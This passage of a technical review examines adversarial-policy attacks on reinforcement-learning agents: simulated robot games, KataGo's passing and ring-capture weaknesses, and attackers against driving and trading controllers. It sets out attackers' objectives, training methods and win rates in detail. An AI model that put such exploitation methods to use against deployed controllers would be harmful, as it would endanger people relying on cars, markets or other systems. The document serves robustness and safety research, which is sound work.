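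Gleave and colleagues also tested whether any unfamiliar behaviour would defeat the victims, using one opponent that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. Each won less than 1% of rounds in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. A humanoid that applies no force presumably collapses, so the runner can cope with a body on the ground, and an attacker needs training to find the postures that make the runner fall. In Kick and Defend, however, these two opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of rounds, so part of the trained attacker's success there did not depend on its training.

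The runner's practice partners had a reason to avoid those postures. According to Guo and colleagues, the original scoring gave a blocker 1,000 points for stopping the runner and staying on its feet, but nothing if it stopped the runner and fell. Gleave and colleagues rewarded their attacker for winning in any position. A hostile opponent in the real world may also have different incentives from the agents a victim trained with.

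Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of the victims' networks, which are the outputs of the networks' internal units, over 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the activations from play against one normal opponent. They then used the model to calculate how probable the other activations were under normal play. Activations from play against the attacker were the least probable. A second analysis, which mapped the activations in two dimensions, showed that play against the attacker also produced more widely spread activations than play against random or normal opponents.

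This fits the idea that the attacker wins by causing unusual activations in the network, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the random opponent almost never beat the runner even though it produced activations only slightly more probable than the attacker's. In Sumo Humans, even normal opponents other than the one used to fit the model produced activations as improbable as the random opponent's, so a deployer who used improbable activations as a warning sign would get false alarms.

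### Whether more dimensions make a victim easier to attack

Gleave and colleagues proposed that a victim becomes more vulnerable as the attacker controls more of the numbers the victim observes. Research on image classifiers had suggested something similar. The evidence from Gleave's team is that in sumo, the attack did much worse with ant bodies, where the opponent's joint positions supply 15 numbers, than with humanoid bodies, where they supply 24.

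This is a single comparison, and the two bodies differ in more than the number of joints. A four-legged robot is harder to topple than a two-legged one, so a bad action does it less harm. Results also varied widely among victims with the same body, from 45% to 88% for the three humanoid wrestlers.

An experiment in a much simpler environment gives evidence against the proposal. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had a robot carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walked on the far side of a road that neither could cross. The robot observed 12 numbers, all exact, and only three described the human, who had no bearing on the task. Five robots trained alongside a human who moved at random, and all scored close to the maximum of 6 points.

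Lim and Soh then trained humans to lower each robot's score. Some learned to loiter near the edge of the map, and the robot stood still until time ran out. Mean scores fell by as much as 126%, ending below zero because the robot received a small penalty for every step. A human trained against one robot also lowered another robot's mean score by 6.05 points, and transferred attackers sometimes lowered scores more than those trained against the victim itself.

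Poor coverage in training explains this better than dimension does. A human who picks a new direction at every step tends to stay near the starting point, so the robots had little practice with a human at the edge of the map. Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human who covered more of the map by walking in the same direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time. The attackers then had no clear effect, and mean scores stayed above 5.2 in every pairing. The network still gave weight to the human's position, so the new robots had not learned to ignore it. Lim and Soh do not make clear whether they trained fresh attackers against these robots, so a new attack might still have succeeded.

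Wu and colleagues tested a second low-dimensional victim, a Pong player that observes only 13 numbers. An attacker trained with Gleave and colleagues' method won about 90% of rounds against it. Wu and colleagues did not run a blinding test, so the attacker may just have been better at Pong.

The dimension of the observation space could still matter indirectly, because a larger space is harder to cover in training. But these results give a deployer no reason to assume that a controller with few inputs is safe.

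### Attackers with better aims or more knowledge

Gleave and colleagues' attacker learns only from wins and losses, and nothing in its training directs it towards the victim's weaknesses. Wu and colleagues added a term that rewards the attacker for changing the victim's behaviour. At each step the attacker maximises

$$L_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda_t \left( \lVert \hat a_\nu - a_\nu \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat o_\nu - o_\nu \rVert_1 \right).$$

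Here $L_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is the standard proximal policy optimisation objective, which trains the attacker to maximise its own reward. The symbols $o_\nu$ and $a_\nu$ are the victim's next observation and action in the recorded game, while $\hat o_\nu$ and $\hat a_\nu$ are predictions of what these would be if the attacker moved differently. Each pair of bars denotes the sum of the absolute differences. The attacker therefore looks for moves that greatly change the victim's action but barely change what the victim observes.

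To make these predictions, Wu and colleagues train two more networks on recorded games. One predicts the victim's next observation, and the other imitates the victim's policy. At each step, they use the imitation network to calculate how much the victim's action depends on the inputs that describe the attacker, and they raise the weight $\lambda_t$ when the dependence is strong. This is meant to make the attacker act oddly when the victim is responding to it.

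In You Shall Not Pass, Wu and colleagues' attack raised the average win rate from about 50% to about 60%, and the attacker reached 50% after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. In Pong, the win rate rose from 90% to 100%. The timing seems to matter most. With a constant weight $\lambda_t$, the attack did no better than Gleave and colleagues' attack, and with random weights it won only about 40% of the time. Results were about the same when Wu and colleagues replaced the imitation of the victim's network with the real one, so keeping the network's parameters secret offers little protection once an attacker has enough recordings.

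Those recordings must include the victim's observations as well as its actions. Wu and colleagues consider this realistic because both players in a game see the same scene. The assumption is reasonable for Pong but poor for driving, because other drivers do not have a car's sensor readings.

Guo and colleagues changed the objective to suit games that are not zero-sum. Their attacker maximises the difference between its own expected return and the victim's:

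$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \left( V_\alpha(\pi_\alpha) - V_\nu(\pi_\alpha) \right).$$

$V_\alpha$ and $V_\nu$ are the expected returns of the attacker and the victim, and both depend only on the attacker's policy because the victim's is frozen. The attacker needs the victim's reward at each step but not its observations. Guo and colleagues argue that players can usually work out this reward from the score and similar statistics. They derive an update rule that, in theory, never reduces $V_\alpha - V_\nu$. The version they run approximates that rule and takes about 1.4 times as long as Gleave and colleagues' attack.

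In Sumo Ants, a win is worth 1,000 points, a loss −1,000, and a draw −1,000 to both players. An attacker that counts only its own points has no reason to prefer a draw to a loss. Under the new objective, which maximises the difference between the attacker's points and the victim's, a loss is worth −2,000 and a draw 0. Guo and colleagues' attacker learned to throw itself to the ground before touching its opponent, which counts as a draw. It won or drew about 88% of rounds, and blinding the victim made almost no difference. The weakness is in the rules, so improving the victim's policy alone would not remove it.

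In the humanoid games, Guo and colleagues' attacker had an average win rate 8 to 24 percentage points higher than Gleave and colleagues' attacker. The largest gain came in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players gather resources and build armies. There, the new attacker won 98% of rounds, compared with 31% for the older method. The game's scoring also gave points during play for collecting resources and killing enemies, which an attacker can accumulate without doing the victim much harm.

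Most of the new method's advantage in this comparison, though, came from giving the older method an unsuitable reward. Gleave and colleagues had rewarded their attacker only for the final result. When Guo and colleagues did the same in StarCraft, both methods reached 98%, although learning took about twice as long as the new method had needed with the extra points. An attacker trained only to reduce the victim's reward failed completely in StarCraft. The two sides start in opposite corners of the map, and the victim had an army by the time the attacker arrived. The attacker had to build up its own strength before it could do any damage.

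In StarCraft, too, it is hard to tell whether an attacker wins by exploiting the victim's weaknesses or by playing better. When the victim could not see Guo and colleagues' attacker, its win rate rose only from 1% to 4%. This test is less informative than it was for the runner, because a StarCraft player that can't see the enemy is badly handicapped. Still, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker may have won by playing better.

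Guo and colleagues tested whether attackers trained against one player could beat another, which matters to anyone who keeps a controller private. In You Shall Not Pass, the strongest attacker trained against one player won 89% of rounds against it and 60% against a different player. Training against a weaker player can also be enough. Attackers trained against half-trained players that won only 18% of their games against fully trained ones still beat the fully trained runner 77% of the time and the fully trained kicker 70%.

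Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, kept the attacker's objective the same but gave it more information about the victim. The attackers played simulated football, with each network controlling a team of eleven, and had access to parts of the victim's network during the match. One attacker received the probabilities the victim gave to each action and the victim's estimate of how well it was doing. Another received the activations of the network's final hidden layer, and a third received all of this information. The action probabilities help the attacker predict the victim's next action. The victim's estimate of how well it is doing, with the sign reversed, is roughly the estimate the attacker would otherwise have to learn for itself.

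All three attackers did better than a black-box attacker across 20 victims. The two that saw activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attacker did after 50 million. Such an attack requires the victim's internal state at every moment of play, which a developer always has but an outsider could rarely get. Casper and colleagues therefore see the method mainly as a tool for finding flaws before release. They count any policy that makes the victim fail as adversarial, and did not test whether their attackers won by exploiting the victim or by playing well. Their black-box attacker also trained for as long as the victims had, so even the improved attacks took a lot of training compared with the runner experiment.

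### How far these results reach

The victims were not strong players. A kicker that fails against a motionless goalkeeper in at least a third of rounds is well below a competent human, and a better-trained policy might have fewer such weaknesses. The StarCraft victim beat the game's scripted opponents more than 94% of the time, but on a small map made for training. These experiments cannot show whether the attack would work on a policy that plays better than people do.

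All of these experiments took place in software. In the MuJoCo simulator, joint readings are exact, falls do no damage, and the attacker can start another round immediately, thousands of times. Gleave and colleagues tested the attacker under the same simulated physics in which it had trained. A physical attacker would have to reproduce the right posture with real motors, and the victim would see it through noisy sensors. The attack might still work under these conditions, or it might depend on details that hold only in simulation.

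Gleave and colleagues also changed a rule in Sumo. In Bansal and colleagues' version, a round was a draw if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, so that an attacker could win without contact. The victims had trained under the old rule, where falling untouched was less clearly a defeat, and some of the rounds decided by a fall would have been draws under that rule. Guo and colleagues kept the draw and chose the victim that best resisted the attack. In their blinding test, the attacker won only 35% of rounds against the sighted victim. You Shall Not Pass does not have this problem, because the runner loses whenever it fails to reach the line.

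## Experiments with superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were mediocre players, so a stronger policy might not have failed as they did. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it plays far better than any human, trained against an opponent that was trying to win, and can look ahead before choosing a move, which the robots could not do.

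### Go and how KataGo plays it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Players may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. White receives a bonus for moving second (6.5 points in these experiments), and whoever holds more of the board after that adjustment wins.

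Before counting the score, human players agree on which stones are dead, meaning that their owner could not save them, and remove those stones. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which are standard for computer Go, don't require any agreement. Each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection in an area that borders only their stones. A single enemy stone left in an area can therefore stop a player from scoring the empty intersections around it.

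KataGo has a neural network with two main outputs. The *policy network* gives a probability to each possible next move, and the *value network* estimates the chance of winning from the present position. KataGo can play straight from the policy network, or it can first run a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Each position it examines is one visit. From a position $x$, the search steps to the next position $c$ with the highest

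$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over all positions the search has examined beyond $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the policy network's probability for the move that leads to $c$, and $S$ counts visits. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that look good so far, and the second favours likely moves that the search has not examined much. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. After the search, KataGo tends to play the move with the most visits.

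Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move, and that at 512 visits it is rated more than 600 points above the top human and would win about 97% of games between them. They reached these figures by chaining match results between programs, which assumes that skill is transitive in ordinary play.

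### How the attacker trains

The attacker trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. The training procedure is nearly the same as KataGo's own, but modified to beat this one opponent.

The attacker learns only from positions where it was its turn to move. In self-play, a program can learn from both sides' moves because it plays both sides. Here, learning from KataGo's moves would teach the attacker to imitate KataGo. For a similar reason, the attacker's network starts from random weights instead of a copy of KataGo's, which makes it more likely to find a strategy other than playing good Go. Gray-box access would not allow copying the weights anyway. The attacker's network is also much smaller than KataGo's, so evaluating a position takes about a fiftieth of the computation.

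The attacker's search samples the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy network. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose replies that are good by the searcher's own standards, so it tends to reject a trap that a good player would see. If KataGo's network gives 80% to ignoring a threat and 20% to defending against it, the attacker's search has KataGo ignore the threat four times out of five, and so gives a high rating to a trap that relies on KataGo ignoring it.

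This is an exact model of KataGo when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo otherwise. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. That version is more accurate but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. An attacker with 600 visits facing a KataGo with 4,096 would need about 2.5 million visits per move, so most of the experiments used the first version.

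An attacker network with random weights would lose every game to KataGo and learn little about winning. KataGo's developers publish its past versions, so Wang and colleagues started with a weaker one and moved to a stronger one each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. Once the attacker could beat the newest version playing without search, they could raise the difficulty further by giving KataGo more search visits per move.

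### The passing attack

The resulting attacker beat the newest version of KataGo, playing without search, in 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training used the equivalent of about 20 days of computation on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker secures one corner of the board, leaves the rest to KataGo, and scatters weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones and win by a wide margin, but it passes as though the game were over. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the attacker scores its corner, while the weak stones prevent KataGo from scoring most of its area.

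Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and on average predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was about to lose by 86. The attacker's much smaller network predicted the results almost exactly, so a neural network can judge these positions. Wang and colleagues think KataGo misjudged them because very few like them had come up in its self-play.

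Much simpler opponents could exploit the same weakness. A fixed routine that placed stones at random near the edge of the board won 45% of games when KataGo played Black without search, usually because of White's bonus points. An older version of KataGo without search lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones completely at random.

A little search stops this attack. At 8 visits per move, the attacker won 15% of games, or 88% if it simulated KataGo's search exactly. At 16 visits, it won only 8% even with exact simulation. At 32 visits it had no success, so people running KataGo at its usual strength would not have noticed the problem.

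Go players might also object that KataGo had really won these games, because two humans would have agreed at the end that the scattered stones were dead, leaving KataGo far ahead. One suggested explanation was that KataGo had learned, or been configured, to stop where a human would. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off all its features for human-style play. KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as an input, and about as much of its training used these rules as any other set. Before counting points, the researchers also removed enemy stones from areas that no sequence of moves could endanger, which favors KataGo more than the plain rules do.

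KataGo therefore made a mistake under the rules it was playing. But the mistake was about when to stop playing, so it is weak evidence about whether a superhuman program can be beaten in the main part of the game.

### The patch and what it missed

Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo's code to stop it from passing too early. The patched program may pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside territory it would keep even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row. The passing attack lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search.

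The patch introduced a new weakness. In a standoff called a *seki*, whichever side plays first loses stones. The right move is to pass, which the patched program often cannot do. Wang and colleagues found this weakness by training an attacker, starting from an early version of KataGo. The attacker learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the patched program, but it lost to the unpatched one.

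They also repeated the original attack against the patched program, again starting from random weights. Training went through 28 stages, the last 17 against the newest version as its search increased from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. It took about 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Most of this went on KataGo's search, since the attacker played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had. The attacker learned a completely different strategy.

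### The cyclic attack

The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the ring. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, follows one game with commentary by Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert. The attacker played poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 the attacker began building a small group in one quarter of the board that any good player would consider dead. KataGo's stones gradually closed around it. From move 74 the attacker used this group to help surround KataGo's ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves.

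KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, and would then have won easily. According to Pelrine, even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo played elsewhere and lost by 83.5 points.

In most such games, KataGo's value network puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. In another game on the same page, the estimate fell from 91% to below 1%, went back above 99%, and swung again before the adversary captured the ring at move 273. The estimate was no use as a warning, because it was highest while the adversary was setting up the capture.

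The scoring objection does not apply to this attack, because KataGo loses its stones by ordinary capture and the attack works about equally well with or without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
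| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits per move throughout. The last two rows are less precise because each comes from only 50 games. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% figure is about 57% to 84%.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, offers an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a large group, the network probably learns to pass a running total from stone to stone. If a group with four liberties forms a line, the total that reaches the end is four. If the two ends join into a ring, the total can go round again, and after two circuits it is eight. A ring that is nearly out of liberties then looks very safe to the network.

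A correct method is harder to learn because it must track which stones it has already counted. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger come up naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so self-play provided almost no training signal for learning such a method. The attacker produces such a ring in nearly every game.

There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Wu found that editing the board to break the ring removes the misjudgement in many positions, even when the tactical situation stays the same. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, one with a complete ring and one without. A few channels in the 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions. KataGo's developers later trained it on ring positions, which changed the same channels.

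The double counting is less certain. Wu was challenged on whether it could be the whole story, since KataGo solves simpler problems with liberties inside a group. He replied that those problems contain no large ring, and put his confidence in the general explanation at more than 70%. Nobody in this exchange had traced the faulty count through the network. The extra training weakened the original attack, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that new versions of the cyclic attack still beat later KataGo networks.

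### How much search helps

With unlimited search, a program would never make a mistake, because it could follow every line to the end of the game. In practice the search must stop somewhere and rely on the value network, which misjudges rings, to estimate who is ahead. If the value network rates every move as winning, the first term of the search formula is about the same for all of them, and the search spreads its visits mostly in proportion to the policy network's move probabilities. The search then finds the danger only if it happens to follow a line to the capture, or close to it.

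Pelrine looked at ten games that KataGo had lost at about 1,600 visits per move and picked out the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten. That much search is feasible, so search offers real protection against a given trap.

However, the attacker in those games had trained only against versions of KataGo with up to 256 visits. Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games where the final attacker had beaten KataGo at 1 million visits. They gave KataGo 1 billion visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five. Training against opponents that search more seems to have taught the attacker to set traps that require looking further ahead. In a sample of 25 games against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 in 25 games from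 the earlier attacker.

The attacker's win rate may also overstate how much search protects KataGo. In most tests, the attacker predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions got worse as KataGo searched more. When Wang and colleagues let an early version of the attacker simulate KataGo's search exactly, it won all its games in a test where the usual method did worse. Some of the protection therefore comes from the attacker using a less accurate simulation to save computation. Searching with 10 million visits also takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow for most uses.

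### Losing to a novice

An attacker can beat KataGo at 4,096 visits without being a strong Go player. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, won both of his games against such an attacker, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the passing attacker by more than 250 points in each of two games, according to *Human games*, another page on the project's website. KataGo beats top professionals, who would easily beat a novice, so the results form a cycle.

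Four games played by one of the researchers would be thin evidence alone, but Wang and colleagues also put the cyclic attacker on a public Go server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games there and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The attacker was at a disadvantage in these games because its search used KataGo's network to predict the human's replies. It might have played better with a good model of its human opponent. Wang and colleagues doubt that such a model would have made much difference, since the attacker also does badly against some versions of KataGo. Some improvement would not close the enormous gap between a beginner and a player who could beat KataGo by ordinary means.

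### A separate attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues independently developed a very similar attack against a private replica of AlphaZero. Their attacker also queried the victim's policy network during its search, and they too raised the victim's visits in steps from 1 to 800. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

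The replica was probably weaker than KataGo. It had never played a human or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through three chains of comparisons with other programs. The estimates ranged from roughly the level of the top 300 human players to slightly above the best. This study alone therefore does not settle whether a superhuman program can be exploited, but it makes it less likely that the KataGo result comes from a peculiarity of KataGo's code.

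Timbers and colleagues also compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they trained the value network. One won about 77% of the games between them. Attackers trained without the step-by-step increase in visits won about 40% of games against this stronger version and 20% against the weaker one. Choosing the version that won more of their games against each other would therefore have meant choosing the one that was easier to exploit. This is a single pair of programs, and the attackers' win rates are only lower limits on what a better attacker could achieve.

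Similarly, about 40% of the way through its training, the cyclic attacker was consistently beating newer versions of KataGo without search, while its win rate against a very early and much weaker version was falling. Pelrine's analysis suggests that the early version also missed the traps, but when it was ahead it played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group. The stronger versions had learned not to waste moves like this.

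### Transfer to other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic attacker against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the true win rates could be from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from about 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo.

Even these low win rates matter, because a beginner should never beat these programs. In the comments on the explainer, one of the study's researchers calculates that a human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250 players. The same researcher reports that the attacker won these games by capturing rings, so both programs share the weakness. David Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on ring positions and found that all three badly misjudged the rings, much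 as KataGo does. Pelrine, who had learned the method from the attacker's games, beat Leela Zero by hand.

The attacker had never trained against Leela Zero, and in its search it kept predicting the replies that KataGo would have made. An attacker trained against Leela Zero would very likely do much better, so the 6.1% does not measure how secure Leela Zero is. Leela Zero shares KataGo's weakness almost completely, even though this attacker's way of exploiting it transferred poorly.

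A low transfer rate can be enough for an attacker who gets many attempts. With a 6.1% chance of winning each game, an attacker would usually lose a single game but would have about a 71% chance of winning at least one of 20 independent games.

The attacks also transferred unevenly between versions of KataGo. The final cyclic attacker did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against the very early one. The passing attacker became so specialised in beating the newest version that its win rate against an older one fell to about 22%. An update can therefore disrupt an attack without removing the underlying weakness.

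### Whether Go is a special case

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and there are reasons to think so. The cyclic attack depends on groups of stones that loop across a large board, and it won games only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger. Go programs also have trouble with other patterns that stretch across the board, such as *ladders*, long forced chases whose outcome can depend on a stone on the far side. KataGo avoids that problem only because its developers added hand-written code to detect ladders. A single capture can also decide a game, so one blind spot can make a program lose a game it was winning. Timbers and colleagues' attacker had much less success in chess, though a better attacker might have succeeded more often.

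In other ways Go should be an easy game to defend. KataGo sees the board exactly and can take its time over a move, and its training opponent was always trying to beat it. A self-driving car has noisy sensors and a fraction of a second to react, and it may never have trained with a hostile driver. The basic cause of KataGo's failure could also arise outside Go. The network learned a shortcut that worked in nearly all its training games, and its opponent was free to steer towards the exceptions.

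Deployers in other fields can't assume that an attacker would win 97% of the time, because that figure depends on how Go works and on how easily Wang and colleagues could practise against KataGo. They also can't take superhuman average performance as evidence that a policy has no such weakness. Go players, including professionals, had practised with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited either weakness.

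## Simulations of driving, trading and drones

Unlike a Go program that loses from a winning position, a driving or trading controller can do badly without making a mistake. Another car can ram it however well it drives, and a large trader's orders move the price for everyone. To establish that an attacker exploits a weakness, a study in these fields has to show that the victim does worse beside the attacker than beside an ordinary participant, and that a better controller would have avoided the harm. Most published simulations show at most the first of these.

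### Cars trained to cause crashes

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained one car to hit another in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The victim was a deep network that had learned to drive round the track and received its distances to the other cars as input. The attacker controlled only its own car. At each step its reward was

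$$R_t = 200\,\eta_t - d_t ,$$

where $\eta_t$ is 1 if a collision has occurred and 0 otherwise, and $d_t$ is the distance between the two cars. For comparison, they trained a second attacker against Olethros, a driving program that plans ahead with a model of the car instead of a learned policy.

The learned driver was a harder target than Olethros by two measures. Averaged over 100 runs, it lasted 51 simulated seconds before the collision, while Olethros lasted 22. The attacker needed about 890 training episodes to learn to attack it, compared with 470 for Olethros. However, the attacker collected a somewhat higher total reward against the learned driver, which Behzadan and Munir count as a sign of weaker robustness.

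The study has no run in which the attacker's car drove normally, so there is no baseline for the 51 seconds. A racing driver that knows its distance to every opponent is also very different from a road car with cameras. Behzadan and Munir describe two subtler aims for an attacker, which are to make the victim hit something else and to use its avoidance manoeuvres to push it off its route. Achieving either would be better evidence of exploitation than ramming, but they tested only direct collisions.

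In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) used Highway-Env, a simple simulator that shows a multi-lane road from above. The victim policy observed the positions and velocities of five nearby vehicles and chose whether to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. It had learned to drive among cars that followed fixed rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes. Srinivasan and colleagues then replaced those cars with attackers, which they rewarded as follows.

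| Outcome | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|
| Only the victim crashes | 1 |
| Both crash | 0.5 |
| Only the attacker crashes | −1 |
| No crash | 0 |

An attacker does best under this scheme by provoking a crash and driving away, which is closer to what a real attacker would want than a head-on collision.

This study does have a baseline, since the same victim had driven among rule-following cars. Its total reward fell when attackers replaced those cars. Srinivasan and colleagues report many collisions, but they give reward curves and no crash rates. The victim also earned reward for speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane, so slower driving or lost lane position could explain some of the fall. This victim doesn't resemble a fielded system either, because it has exact observations and five possible actions.

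### Crashes that no driver could avoid

If an attacker swerves into a car at close range while a barrier blocks the other side, even a perfect driver would crash. Behzadan and Munir use the term *inevitable collision state* for a situation in which the vehicle will collide whatever it does next. A crash that starts from such a state shows a flaw in the victim only if the victim could have avoided entering that state. Neither driving study checked whether its victims could have avoided their crashes. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) objects to the general practice of training attackers to maximise collisions, because the resulting count mixes failures of the driving system with crashes that no reasonable driving could have prevented.

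The share of unavoidable crashes can be large. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models to invent dangerous traffic scenarios in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. Its rule labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly beforehand, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or more free space ahead than

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5 \text{ metres},$$

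where $v$ is its speed and $a$ is a braking rate of 6.5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), this comes to about 32 metres. In one test setup, only 40% of the collisions of CARLA's built-in autopilot were avoidable by this rule, so a plain count would have overstated its failures two and a half times. For a learning-based controller in the same setup, the figure was 84%.

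Even this rule favors the attacker, because it allows no reaction time and labels a collision "avoidable" if the car could have prevented it by braking at any single moment. A car with an open road ahead one second before someone cuts in front of it gets this label, although it had no reason to brake at that point. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead requires that both the camera and the laser scanner detected the other vehicle in at least 90% of the last 60 frames. A car that meets this requirement could see the danger but may still have been unable to stop.

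Rules of fault from ordinary traffic don't solve the problem, because an attacker can plan around them. The benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) counts a car as at fault if it drives into a vehicle ahead, but not if another vehicle hits it from behind. An attacker can therefore pull in front of the victim and brake hard, causing a crash that the victim can't avoid but is held responsible for. The rule would also miss a real flaw if an attacker makes the victim brake needlessly and a third car runs into it. *REFINE* (2022) uses a stricter definition, under which a car is not at fault if it is stationary or never collides while moving. It suggests a variant that would also require the car to leave those around it enough time to stop, which would catch the needless braking.

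A more direct test would replace the victim with a competent reference driver, at the same position and speed, against the same attacker. Crashes that the reference driver avoids would point to a weakness in the victim. Behzadan and Munir's comparison of two drivers is close to this test, but each driver faced an attacker trained specifically against it.

### Attacks on the car's inputs

Some driving papers sound as though they study hostile drivers when they study falsified data. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, train an "adversary" by reinforcement learning to make a learned driver crash, and they compare attacks by collision rate. Their adversary has no vehicle. At each step it decides whether to attack and which action it would like the victim to take, and a separate routine works out how to alter the victim's observation $s_t$ to bring that about:

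$$s'_t = s_t + x_t\,\delta_t, \qquad \lVert \delta_t \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \sum_t x_t \le \Gamma .$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 when the adversary attacks and 0 when it waits, $\delta_t$ is the alteration, $\epsilon$ is the most that any single input may change, and $\Gamma$ is the number of attacks allowed per episode. The routine needs access to the victim's policy to compute $\delta_t$, and the attacker needs access to the car's data. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains what it calls an adversarial policy, whose output also perturbs the car's observations. A high collision rate in either paper is evidence about false inputs, so it is of little use to a deployer worried about other drivers.

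### Trading against a learned trader

In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) attacked three learned traders in ABIDES, a market simulator. Many programs trade in ABIDES through a shared *order book*, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The victims were a basic network, an ensemble that switches between three learning algorithms, and a program developed by an industrial partner. The attacker could act only by trading, and it started with the same budget as the victim.

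The attacker's reward depended partly on its own money and partly on how far its orders changed the probability that the victim's network gave to the victim's chosen action. Training the attacker therefore required the victim's output both with and without the attacker's order. Ataiefard and Hemmati justify this by saying that traders' decisions are public on many platforms. But a public trade shows what the victim did, not the probabilities behind it, so their attacker knew more than an ordinary trader would.

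Each simulated trading day ran twice, once with the attacker and once without, for 50 days in each of three market configurations. The ranges below cover the three configurations.

| Victim | Fall in victim's returns | Attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 83–95% | 14–20% |
| Ensemble | 74–75% | 21–29% |
| Industrial partner's program | 64–71% | 38–43% |

Only 10% to 18% of the victims' losses came from trading directly with the attacker. The rest came from the attacker's effect on the market. Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that it pushed the order book into states the victims had rarely met in training, which would be the same mechanism as in the robot and Go attacks. The experiment doesn't confirm this, because it compares the attacked market with one that has no attacker, and any additional trader with that much money would have moved prices. The missing control, equivalent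 to Gleave and colleagues' random opponent, is a trader with the same budget that buys and sells at random or simply for profit.

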